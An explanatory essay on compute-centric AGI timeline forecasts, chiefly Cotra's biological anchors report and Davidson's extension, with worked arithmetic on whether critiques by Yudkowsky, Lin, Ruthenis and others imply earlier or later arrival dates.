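# Do critiques of compute-centric forecasting imply longer or shorter AI timelines?

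## What is a compute-centric forecast, and what can a critic dispute in it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Forecasters state their views on when it will arrive as a timeline, a probability distribution over the arrival date. They usually quote only the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A compute-centric forecast derives this distribution from computing power. Forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI, project how much computation developers will be able to buy and how efficiently algorithms will use it, and find the year in which developers will first have enough.

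The best known of these forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which people in the field call Bio Anchors. She wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and Tom Davidson extended it in a 2023 report for the same foundation. Some critics argue that the method puts AGI too far off, and others that it puts AGI too near.

### Compute, effective compute and the requirement

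Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network, which means running it on enormous numbers of examples and adjusting the parameters along the way. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's February 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need about twelve days for that. The figures in this subject range from 10²³ to 10⁴¹ and beyond, so people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Six OOMs are a factor of a million.

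Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Davidson puts hardware and algorithms on one scale by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it, and calls the product effective compute. In his example, one FLOP run with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten run with 2020 software.

The other side of the comparison is the compute requirement, the FLOP needed to train AGI with the algorithms of a given year, normally 2020. Both reports define it as the amount of compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained the system, given two to five years to experiment with that compute. Algorithmic progress can be counted as a falling requirement or as rising effective compute, but not as both.

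The rule that joins the two quantities is short: AGI arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

### Cotra's biological anchors

No one has trained AGI, so no one can measure the requirement. Cotra turned to biology for quantities that might bound it, which she called anchors. Her main line of reasoning starts from the brain, which has perhaps 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second and doing roughly one FLOP of work when it fires. She assumed that a network built with 2020 methods would be about ten times less efficient, so that it would run on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks she inferred that such a system would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training cost is then a product:

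training FLOP = (FLOP per second of running) × (seconds of experience per data point) × (number of data points)

The number of data points grows with the parameter count raised to a power of about 0.8, which Cotra estimated from existing networks, so ten times the parameters require about six times the data. The middle term, the horizon, is how much experience the system must go through before it gets one useful piece of feedback. Predicting the next word of a text gives feedback at once, while running a company may take years to show whether a decision was good. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long cases. Multiplying the terms gives roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon, so the medium case, at about 8.8 hours or 32,000 seconds, needs about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

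She added three further anchors and gave each a weight, her probability that it describes the cheapest way to train the system.

| Anchor | Where the number comes from | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | ~10²⁷ FLOP (~10²⁸ after an adjustment) | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after about 32 seconds | ~10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
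| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | ~3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after about 8.8 hours | ~3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after about a year | ~10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | ~10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement exceeds every anchor | no figure | 10% |

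Cotra adjusted the lifetime anchor, a biological estimate, on economic grounds. A brain performs only about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Even after she multiplied that by a thousand, the anchor implied a fair chance that some company could already have trained a transformative system for an ordinary research budget, and none had. She therefore ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest published training run of 2019, and discounted values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. For the case in the last row of the table, she assumed that the system would not arrive this century, so her forecast includes a one-in-ten chance of "not before 2100" whatever happens to chips or budgets.

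The rest of the model concerns supply. Cotra had three inputs:

- **Algorithms.** Hernandez and Brown had found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to one halving every two to three years, since researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that nobody has yet performed.
- **Hardware price.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she had the price halve every 2.5 years.
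- **Spending.** The costliest run to date had used a little over $1 million. She projected $1 billion by 2025 and a doubling every two years after that, up to a ceiling of 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest economy.

The resulting forecast gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten walk-through of the report. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the report's figures for 2036, where Cotra's best guess was 18%, but her conservative settings gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%. She circulated the report as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux".

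### What Davidson's model adds

In Cotra's model, algorithms and chip prices improve on a fixed schedule, however much money or labour goes into them. Davidson replaced the schedule with a model from growth economics, in which progress depends on research effort and becomes harder as the easy gains run out. In Davidson's model, effective compute in the largest training run is software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

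His second change was to let AI contribute to the research before AGI exists. To estimate how capable AI would be along the way, he introduced the FLOP gap, which is the effective compute needed for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks divided by the effective compute needed for AI that can perform 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. His best guess is four OOMs, and he considers one to eight plausible. As training runs cross the gap, AI takes over more tasks in software and hardware research, which speeds up progress. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report, he guessed that AI at the 20% mark would already speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

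In a toy version of the forecast, human investment alone raises effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year at first, and by about 0.4 once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips used in a single training run. At an average of 0.5 a year, closing a gap of four OOMs takes eight years. When Davidson modelled the research bottlenecks more carefully, it took about twelve years, and when he also let AI do part of the research, it took about five.

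His median date for AGI is 2043. He gives the Bio Anchors median as 2053, a year later than the figure Alexander reports. Both forecasts use the same distribution for the compute requirement, so the ten-year difference comes entirely from the supply side: a higher ceiling on spending, help from automation, and the possibility of using very large amounts of compute to run AI systems as well as train them.

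### The arithmetic of waiting

With steady growth, the rule reduces to one division:

years to wait = (log₁₀ of the requirement − log₁₀ of effective compute today) ÷ yearly growth in OOMs

Alexander uses a gap of 12 OOMs from 2020, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but later measurements put it nearer 10.7 times. At 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 OOMs, growing 12 OOMs takes 21.6 years, until 2041. At 10.7 times a year, or 1.029 OOMs, it takes 11.7 years, until 2031.

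| Yearly growth of effective compute | Gap of 10 OOMs | Gap of 12 OOMs | Gap of 14 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times (0.556 OOMs) | 18.0 years | 21.6 years | 25.2 years |
| 10.7 times (1.029 OOMs) | 9.7 years | 11.7 years | 13.6 years |

Changing the requirement by two OOMs, a factor of 100, shifts the date by 3.6 years in the slow case and by 1.9 in the fast one. The faster compute grows, the fewer years a given change in the requirement shifts the date. Changing the growth rate instead rescales the entire wait. A critic who kept the slow growth rate would have to lower the requirement by about 5.5 OOMs, a factor of some 300,000, to shorten the wait from 21.6 years to 11.7.

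The choice of anchor can change a forecast by years. The short and long horizons are seven OOMs apart, a distance that takes 12.6 years to cover at the slow rate and 6.8 at the fast one. Someone with good reason to believe in one end of the range should therefore have a noticeably different timeline from someone who believes in the other. Alexander writes that the choice among the three horizons barely registers over a distance of twelve OOMs. He is right about the weighted average, which scarcely moves if one keeps only the middle anchor, because the high and low anchors offset each other.

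The division is an illustration, and neither report's median comes from it. In Cotra's model, spending rises about a thousandfold by 2025, but after that her three inputs together add only about 0.4 OOMs a year. With her settings, spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s and can then grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* points out that the gains from algorithms and chip prices also reach limits, after about 45 and 50 years respectively. This is why her probability curve flattens late in the century. These slowdowns make her date later than constant growth would. In Davidson's model, feedback from automation makes the date earlier. Both reports also start from a spread of possible requirements, while the formula takes a single number.

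In 2022, Alexander changed several inputs to Cotra's spreadsheet at once, which gives some idea of how the full model responds. He cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth to 2%, and assumed that hardware prices halve more slowly, every 3.5 years, while algorithmic progress halves compute requirements faster, every 1.5 years. He also dropped the genome anchor and weighted the other five equally. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. In Astral Codex Ten he treated this as a small change, though the 13-year shift is longer than the whole wait in the fast case above.

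### What a critic can dispute

A critic first has to check which event a forecast predicts. Cotra's target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI might be many systems working together, and it need not match a human professional at every task. Strictly, she calculated the year in which someone could afford to train such a system. Davidson forecast AGI, and he separately tracked when developers could run enough copies to replace every human doing the work. Because of these different definitions, two forecasters can agree on every number in the model and still give dates that are years apart.

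The most visible target for critics is the size of the compute requirement. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett observed that Cotra's combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra conceded that its weights rest on intuitive priors, which may differ between people. An objection to a particular anchor, such as that researchers will need far less computation than evolution used, changes only the numerator of the division.

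The growth rates received less attention at first, although they affect the forecast more than the compute requirement does. Barnett noted that Cotra had spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Cotra herself said she had spent the least on algorithmic progress, and her forecast for it rested mainly on one study of image classifiers.

A critic can also accept every number and reject the rule. Davidson lists some ways it could fail. His model leaves out data and training environments, delays, and the possibility that AGI comes from a new algorithmic paradigm instead of from scaling up current methods. Alexander illustrates a more basic worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once shipyards can build them as large as the moon. The scientist might forecast the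 growth of ships perfectly and still be wrong about space travel, because size is the wrong thing to measure.

Cotra presented the rule as approximate and distinguished the year in which a single huge training run becomes affordable from the year in which transformative AI arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten, she found reasons to treat the affordability date as an upper limit on the arrival date and other reasons to treat it as a lower limit, and she compromised by using it as a central estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, relied on this distinction when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects AGI earlier, rejected the whole method. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make, both about how developers will build transformative AI and about how its compute estimates bear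 on an overall judgement of the date. This defence is fair to the report, but if the affordability date is only a proxy, a forecaster needs some further reason to think that transformative AI will arrive near that date and not well before or after it, and the compute model cannot provide one.

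## How can the same objection make the date later or earlier?

Critics of compute-centric forecasts often object that the models count FLOP and leave out ideas. That objection can make AGI look further away or nearer, depending on what the missing idea would do.

One critic may believe that scaling up today's methods will never produce AGI without a new idea. AGI then requires both the compute and the idea, so it arrives when the later of the two does. Another critic may believe that scaling would eventually work, but that somebody could find a method that needs less compute before then. The idea is then an alternative to scaling, so AGI arrives at the earlier of the two dates. Other critics take no position on when a new idea will come. They argue that because AI researchers keep changing their methods, the compute needs of today's methods are poor evidence about the date. A forecaster they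 persuade will give the compute model less weight, and the forecast will move towards whatever date that forecaster would have believed without the model, which could be later or earlier.

Forecasters have left out both requirements and shortcuts before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would match human intelligence around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach the 10¹³ operations per second that he attributed to the brain. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay against this whole family of forecasts, Yudkowsky grants that Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, which arrived in 2008, but AGI did not arrive with it. Moravec had, among other things, counted the computation needed to run a mind and left out the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky also recalls a calculation from about 2006 that made the opposite mistake. Somebody on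 the internet added up the computation in every animal brain that had ever existed, got something like 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was nowhere near. That person had overlooked gradient descent, the method developers now use to train neural networks, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error instead of relying on random mutations. Yudkowsky guesses that gradient descent took about ten orders of magnitude off the estimate.

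### A worked example

Suppose that developers will have enough compute to train AGI with known methods at the start of 2032. Suppose also that there is an idea nobody has had yet, and that from the start of 2027 researchers find it at a constant rate of r per year, so that their chances are no better or worse in the tenth year of looking than in the first. The probability that they have found it after t years is

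P(found by t) = 1 − e^(−rt)

and the median wait is ln 2 ÷ r, or about 0.69 ÷ r.

At a rate of 0.05 a year, the median wait for the idea is 13.9 years, so its median date is late 2040. If AGI needs the idea, the median for AGI also moves to late 2040, almost nine years after the compute becomes available. If the idea is only an alternative route, the median for AGI stays at 2032. Researchers have a 22% chance of finding the idea within five years, which would bring AGI forward, but that chance would have to reach 50% to move the median.

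If researchers find the idea at a rate of 0.25 a year, the median date for finding it is late 2029, and the effects reverse. If the idea is an extra requirement, the forecast's median stays at 2032, because researchers have a 71% chance of finding the idea before the compute is ready, which leaves a 29% chance of delay. If the idea is an alternative route, the forecast's median moves to late 2029.

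If the compute date is known and AGI also requires a new idea, the median AGI date is the later of the compute date and the idea's own median date. If the idea is instead an alternative route to AGI, the median is the earlier of the two. Proving that AGI needs something besides compute therefore rules out an earlier date but doesn't establish a later one, unless the critic also argues that the missing ingredient will arrive after the compute. Similarly, a critic who points to a possible shortcut must also argue that researchers will find it before the compute date.

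Real forecasters do not know the compute date either. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start of 2027 and the start of 2037, so that its median is still 2032, and suppose that it is independent of the date of the idea. The two rules become

extra requirement: P(AGI by t) = P(compute by t) × P(idea by t)

alternative route: P(AGI by t) = 1 − P(no compute by t) × P(no idea by t)

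| What the idea does | Compute date | Slow idea (0.05 a year) | Fast idea (0.25 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra requirement | Start of 2032 | Late 2040 | Start of 2032 |
| Alternative route | Start of 2032 | Start of 2032 | Late 2029 |
| Extra requirement | Any time from 2027 to 2037 | Late 2040 | Spring 2033 |
| Alternative route | Any time from 2027 to 2037 | Late 2030 | Late 2028 |

When the compute date is uncertain, an idea that AGI needs causes some delay even if researchers will probably find it early, and a shortcut makes AGI arrive somewhat sooner even if they will probably find it late. AGI's median date is never before the median for the compute or the idea if it needs both, and never after either median if one is enough. For example, if the two dates are independent and both have a median of 2032, the chance of AGI by 2032 is 25% when AGI needs both and 75% when either is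 enough.

These figures shrink if the date when compute suffices and the date when the idea is found are linked. Researchers may find ideas faster when they have more compute for experiments, in which case the idea would tend to come sooner when compute is abundant. In the extreme case, the idea is always found just as compute becomes sufficient, and AGI arrives on the same date whether it needs the idea or could be built without it.

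Many people will not know whether an idea is a necessity or a shortcut. For any date, the chance that both of two events have happened plus the chance that at least one has equals the sum of their separate chances. So a forecaster who gives even odds to the two possibilities should forecast as if a coin flip decided whether AGI arrives on the compute date or the idea's date. With the compute date fixed at 2032, the slow idea gives an 11% chance of AGI before 2032 and a 39% chance after it, while the fast idea gives 36% before and 14% after. The median is 2032 in both cases, but the forecast is now spread widely around that date.

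### Is the forecast a soft upper bound?

A soft upper bound on the date is a year by which AGI will probably have arrived, because a known method would work by then, although a better method could produce it sooner. The bound is soft because the known method might fail. Late in his essay, Yudkowsky discusses whether Cotra's forecast is a bound of this kind. The essay is a dialogue and he wrote both sides, so its "OpenPhil" may not argue as the real foundation would.

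For most of the essay, Yudkowsky argues both that nobody can date AGI from compute and that Cotra's figure is predictably too high. The date depends on the available hardware, what researchers know, and how much hardware AGI takes at a given level of knowledge, and people can graph only the hardware. He compares the forecasters to someone who believes that the IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Such a person could put the present threshold at 200 and the cleverest living people at 190, and announce that the danger begins in 15 years. The announcement would be worthless even if the rate of decline were exactly right, because nobody knows the present threshold. He thinks Cotra's figure is too high because knowledge accumulates, so the compute needed for the most efficient known way to build AGI can only fall.

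His imagined OpenPhil asks whether the calculation doesn't at least set a soft upper bound on the compute requirement and, if it does, how it can be uninformative about that requirement. Yudkowsky answers that a bound presupposes a method that works. He suspects that if developers scaled GPT-3's design up to the size of a brain, it would stop improving at around the level of a GPT-4, which did not exist when he was writing.

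OpenPhil then asks him to choose between two positions. If the modelled method would work without much more compute than the model allows, the forecast is a soft upper bound, and he can say that better methods will predictably get there sooner. If instead nobody knows how to turn that much compute into a mind, and this ignorance will add orders of magnitude to the compute needed, the forecast is not a bound, and he can no longer say that it is predictably too late.

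Yudkowsky admits that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position. He now argues that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, based on his own model of the world, he thinks the report's timelines are too long.

The revision is consistent because the choice he was given leaves out the case where the known method fails and the idea that replaces it needs less compute than developers already have. In that case, AGI arrives whenever researchers find the idea, regardless of the compute date. In the worked example, that means late 2040 for the slow idea and late 2029 for the fast one. Someone can therefore deny that the forecast is a bound and still expect AGI sooner, if they have their own reasons to think the idea is close.

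But once he has separated "uninformative" from "too long", the flaws in Cotra's report no longer support an early date. His case for one then depends entirely on his own model, little of which appears in the essay. He says he has not tried to work out a median and thinks it harmful to name years. He concedes only that his behaviour seems to imply a median "well before 2050".

The track record of past forecasts doesn't support Yudkowsky's case for an earlier date either. OpenPhil suggests that his reasoning, applied in 1988, would have led Moravec to expect AGI before 2010, since engineers would surely find something more efficient than biology. Yudkowsky concedes that the criticism has some weight, but he answers that Moravec's estimate was close to irrelevant and that the right response at the time was "I don't know". That is a good reason to discard an estimate, but it doesn't show whether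 the estimate is too early or too late. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that past forecasters such as Moravec expected AI too soon, so Yudkowsky has the harder task of showing that this forecast puts it too late. A new method might also need more compute than today's, just as today's needs far more than Moravec imagined.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who commented on the essay, thought OpenPhil made the stronger case in the exchange. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the report's median was too late, but he reached that conclusion by accepting the bound. He thought the compute in Cotra's long-horizon case would probably be enough for AGI, which could well need less. He did not accept that the whole approach was misguided. When he used Cotra's model, he replaced her six anchors with his own distribution over the compute requirement but kept her rule for the date, which Yudkowsky wanted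 to discard.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered that the report was about bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he quotes a passage in which Cotra says that, by the time developers can afford one particular route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route "or any cheaper route". She concluded that her probabilities should be underestimates if the route works and her affordability dates are right. She had therefore already allowed for alternative routes, including ones not based on modern machine learning.

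Yudkowsky had called the assumption that the known route works tentative and probably false, but Karnofsky calls a slightly modified version of it "tentative and probably true". Karnofsky does not think GPT-3's exact design would work, but he considers something close to it a strong contender, especially with decades to improve the methods and training environments.

In the worked example, with the compute date at 2032 and the slow idea, let p be the probability that the known route works. If it works, AGI arrives by 2032 at the latest. If it fails, AGI also needs the idea, which has a 22% chance of arriving by the start of 2032. The chance of AGI by then is p + 0.22 × (1 − p), which reaches 50% when p is about 36%. Someone who gives the known route a 40% chance, and so thinks it will probably fail, still has a median of 2032. At 25% the median moves to early 2035, and at 10% to late 2038.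 So 2032 remains an upper bound on the median for someone mildly pessimistic about current methods, and only someone fairly sure that they will fail should discard it.

Cotra also thought that the balance between requirements and shortcuts would change over time. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, she expects her model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI in the very short term, such as around 2025, because developers might have the compute but still lack datasets, robustness tests or regulatory approval. She expects the model to underestimate the probability for a date such as 2075, because by then somebody would probably have found an entirely different path.

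The reasoning applies to any compute date. In the worked example, researchers have a 22% chance of finding the slow idea within five years and a 53% chance of finding it within fifteen. If the compute arrives in 2032, an idea that AGI needs will probably still be missing and delay it. If the compute arrives in 2042, researchers will probably have found the idea already, and if it is a shortcut, it will probably have led to AGI before the compute arrived. Later measurements suggest that compute should grow faster in the model, which would make missing requirements a bigger concern and shortcuts a smaller one.

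In the reply, Karnofsky gives his own median for transformative AI as about 2060. This fits awkwardly with calling 2052 a soft upper bound, since people who regard it as one should have earlier medians. He explains that he and Cotra both tend to adjust towards later dates because of a general burden of proof, and that he does so more than she does. Cotra settled on a central estimate, but some of her technical advisers thought her probabilities were too low. The people who accepted the bound ended up on both sides of it because they disagreed about how sceptical a forecaster should be before looking at any model.

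### Does humility mean a later date?

Yudkowsky had met someone in the effective altruism movement who was puzzled, even offended, that he did not move his timeline towards Open Philanthropy's in proportion to his uncertainty. He gave this argument to a character called Humbali at the end of the essay, and made clear that Open Philanthropy itself does not reason this way.

Humbali argues that anyone who might be wrong should move towards a probability distribution with higher entropy. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, and for N equally likely years it is log₂ N bits. Yudkowsky concentrates his probability in the years before 2050, so his distribution is narrower than Cotra's and has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that Yudkowsky should move towards a later date.

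The reply applies Humbali's argument to a more extreme case. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so somebody might guess that it will take about another 50,000. A distribution with that median has far more entropy than Cotra's, but it also implies a roughly 99% probability that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, which Humbali admits he would call overconfident. He retreats to the position that a median of about 30 years, with the probability spread over a century, is as uncertain as anyone could reasonably be. But he has chosen that distribution because it seems reasonable to him and to the people whose opinions he respects, not because of its entropy.

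The error is to assume that a wider distribution must have a later median. The median moves only when probability shifts from one side of it to the other. Suppose one forecaster considers the twenty years from 2041 to 2060 equally likely and rules out all others. The median is the end of 2050 and the entropy is 4.3 bits. A second forecaster considers the forty years from 2027 to 2066 equally likely. This distribution is twice as wide and has one more bit of entropy, but its median is the end of 2046, four years earlier. A reader of the essay made the same point about Cotra's forecast, noting that moving some probability from the peak around 2050 to the next few years can make the distribution both less certain and earlier.

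Humbali's instinct has some merit when a forecast is very near. AGI cannot arrive in the past, so someone who expects it in three years can widen the distribution only a little toward the present but without limit toward the future. Even then, stretching the later half of the distribution makes the average later but leaves the median unchanged, which is one reason it matters which of the two a forecaster is quoting.

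Earlier in the essay, Humbali applies a gentler version of the argument to the estimate of 10⁴³ operations for evolution. He says that an unknown error is equally likely in either direction, so a careful person should widen the interval and leave the median alone. This works only if one has no clue about the error's direction. Yudkowsky thought he had one, because re-running evolution is what one would do with no understanding of minds at all, and people were bound to learn something. He moves his own timelines a little later because events have tended to run more slowly than he guessed, but he sees no reason to adjust them again merely because he might be wrong in some unspecified way.

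### What the forecaster falls back on

Some objections do give a forecaster good grounds for doubting a model, and then the question is what should replace it. A simple way to handle this is to assign a probability w that the compute model is worthless as evidence, and to mix it with the distribution that the forecaster would hold in its absence:

new forecast = (1 − w) × compute model + w × fallback

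One fallback is to forecast from how long people have tried without success. The guess of another 50,000 years follows a rule of thumb by which the median remaining wait equals the wait so far. More generally, the chance of success within the next t years, after T years of trying, is t ÷ (T + t). If we count from about 1956, when AI became an organised field, T is 71 years at the start of 2027 and the median is 2098. Counting from the origin of the species gives the absurd answer that Humbali rejected, and the rule doesn't specify a starting point. In 2021 Davidson developed a more careful method of this general kind, called semi-informative priors. Forecasters may instead extrapolate the recent progress of AI systems. If they think that progress is fast, they might use the constant rate of 0.25 a year, which puts the median in late 2029.

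The table shows the median date when the compute model gives the start of 2032 and an objection reduces the model's weight by a given share.

| Weight taken from the compute model | Fallback: record of failure since 1956 | Fallback: fast current trend |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Start of 2032 | Start of 2032 |
| 60% | Early 2041 | Start of 2032 |
| 80% | Mid-2069 | Late 2030 |
| 100% | 2098 | Late 2029 |

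An objection that halves the forecaster's trust in the model does not move the median. One that removes all trust moves it by 66 years in one case and by about two years in the opposite direction in the other. A fast trend is also not fully independent of the compute model, because developers achieved much of the recent progress by using more compute. A critic who denies that compute leads to AGI must therefore explain why the trend should continue all the way there.

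The right value of w depends on the objection. Yudkowsky argues for something close to 100%. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but he points out that nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks that brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy, and that forecasters fail to notice only because they know so little about how either of them computes. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky lists the conditions under which he would take a forecast based on watts seriously. There would have to be a way to count only the power that does useful computing, and no better measure available. AI would also have to improve steadily as its power use rose, do roughly what insects can do when using as much power as an insect, and be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use just as it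 began to succeed at vision and speech. Karnofsky thinks that computation meets conditions like these and that watts do not. If he is right, the comparison with the brain is weak evidence but deserves more than zero weight.

Yudkowsky also objects to the forecast because of its result. He cites Charles Platt's generalisation that any forecast of strong AI will put it thirty years away, and notes that a 2020 report with a median around 2050 fits it. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line through past forecasts and at first thought it fitted quite well. Karnofsky disagreed, and when Barnett ran a regression, the trend predicted a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. After Barnett left out all forecasts of dates beyond 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky added that if AGI does arrive around the middle of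 the century, people who said "a few decades" in recent decades were not doing badly. Even if Platt's generalisation held exactly, it would give no reason to move the date earlier rather than later, because forecasters who always answer "thirty years" would do so whether AGI was five years away or a hundred.

Discrediting Cotra's biological estimate affects each person's date differently because they fall back on very different views. Karnofsky starts from the ordinary intuition that AGI is nowhere near and can be ignored, perhaps along with semi-informative priors. For him the estimate is mainly a reason to expect AGI sooner than most people do, so his date gets later if a critic discredits it. He also says that the report contains no positive argument against someone who has short timelines for unrelated reasons. Against such a person he would point to the lack of strong arguments for an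 early date and to the burden of proof. Yudkowsky's median was already well before 2050, and reading the report did not change it, so discrediting the report does not change it either. Alexander began with a mixture of the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and a survey of 352 AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, which gave a median of 2062. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's median lies between the two, so believing her would barely change his date. Doubting her would therefore barely change it either.

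One reader of *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* accepted a burden of proof that favors later dates as a rule for estimating when AGI will arrive, but objected to it as a rule for deciding what to do. The reader argued that people who prepare early for AGI that comes late lose less than people who have done nothing when it arrives. The person who replied agreed, and said they often acted as though only ten to fifteen years remained, partly because work done on that assumption would matter most.

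## If AGI needs a new idea, is it further away?

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the published criticisms of Cotra's evolution anchor, with the likely effect of each on the forecast. Under "paradigm shift", it lists Jennifer Lin's criticism, which might put the date more than 30 years later, and Yudkowsky's, which would bring it drastically closer. A paradigm shift is a change of method large enough that an old estimate of the compute requirement no longer applies. Lin suspects that AGI cannot arrive without one, which makes it an extra requirement, while Yudkowsky expects researchers to find one that gives them an alternative route to AGI using less compute.

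### Why a missing idea might mean a later date

Cotra estimated the cost of training a transformative system with methods close to those of 2020. In April 2022, Lin asked in *A review of the bio anchors report* whether those methods would work at any scale. The review later won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, and the judges drew two arguments from it. The first is that the network architectures of 2022 (the networks' parts and how they connect) might not scale up to AGI. The second is that nobody knows how to specify a space of architectures that contains one that would scale and that a computer could search efficiently.

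The argument about search undermines the fallback in Cotra's model, which is that if every clever method fails, developers could in principle rerun natural selection with the 10⁴¹ FLOP of her evolution anchor. They would first have to specify which designs the search may try. Natural selection varied genes, and the variations it could reach happened to include the human brain. If developers allow too few designs, they leave out the one that would work, and if they allow too many, the search may never reach it. A reader who replied to Lin's review took the worry to be that even 10⁴⁴ FLOP might not be enough.

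Lin thought that a rerun of evolution would also need a complex simulated world, and simulated senses and limbs to connect each design to it. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she did not expect building these to delay progress, given the state of virtual reality, though running the simulation might use a significant share of the compute. Nobody has a starting point comparable to virtual reality for the search space.

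Lin's case against existing architectures is narrower. Cotra had cited the ability of a large enough neural network to approximate almost any function as a point in favour of deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. Lin objected that this is no evidence that deep learning will lead to transformative AI, because training may not find a network that approximates the desired function. Her analysis dealt with feedforward networks, in which information passes only from input to output. When a reader complained that other architectures are far more capable, she agreed that she had given no crisp argument that they would fail.

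The reader who replied to Lin's review thought the dispute came down to different intuitions about how likely it is that the brain relies on some special architecture that neither today's algorithms nor a feasible search would reach. The reader estimated Lin's probability at about 50% and Cotra's at 10%, and considered 5% generous.

Cotra gave this case a 10% weight in her model and assumed that it would rule out transformative AI this century. If she kept that assumption but raised the weight to 50%, her chance of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from almost 80% to about 44%, and her median would move past 2100. With a 5% weight instead of 10%, her chance by 2100 would rise to about 84% and her median would move a year or two earlier.

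Most of the delay comes from assuming that researchers can't find the missing architecture. Suppose instead that they can, at the slow rate of 0.05 a year used earlier, starting in 2022, and that AGI then needs the compute Cotra estimated. They have a 78% chance of finding the architecture by 2052. Even with a 50% chance that AGI needs it, the chance of transformative AI by 2052 is 49%, against Cotra's 50%. A missing idea adds little delay when the compute is three decades away anyway. To get a delay of more than 30 years, a critic has to argue that researchers will take many decades to find the architecture, and evidence for that is much harder to find.

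In March 2025, *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) predicted that none of the known ways of improving AI would be enough for AGI (or for "autonomous AI" or "transformative AI", if readers already call current systems AGI). Thane Ruthenis expected larger training runs on text to keep producing gains, but thought these would have less and less to do with models becoming generally smarter. His evidence was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that he found only subtly better than GPT-4, although he admitted that it had slightly exceeded his expectations. He also expected reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model when its written-out reasoning leads to a correct answer, to make models reliable where a computer can easily check the answer. He did not think this skill would carry over to other fields.

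His explanation is that large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, can solve problems whose solutions appear in their training data, and close variants of them. This would explain why, as many users report, a model can do one task superbly and fail at another that any person would find just as easy. It would also account for what he considered the main gap, which is that models lose track of a long task once its details no longer fit any template they have memorised. With more templates, a model can go on for longer before it gets lost, but he did not expect more scaling to remove the limit.

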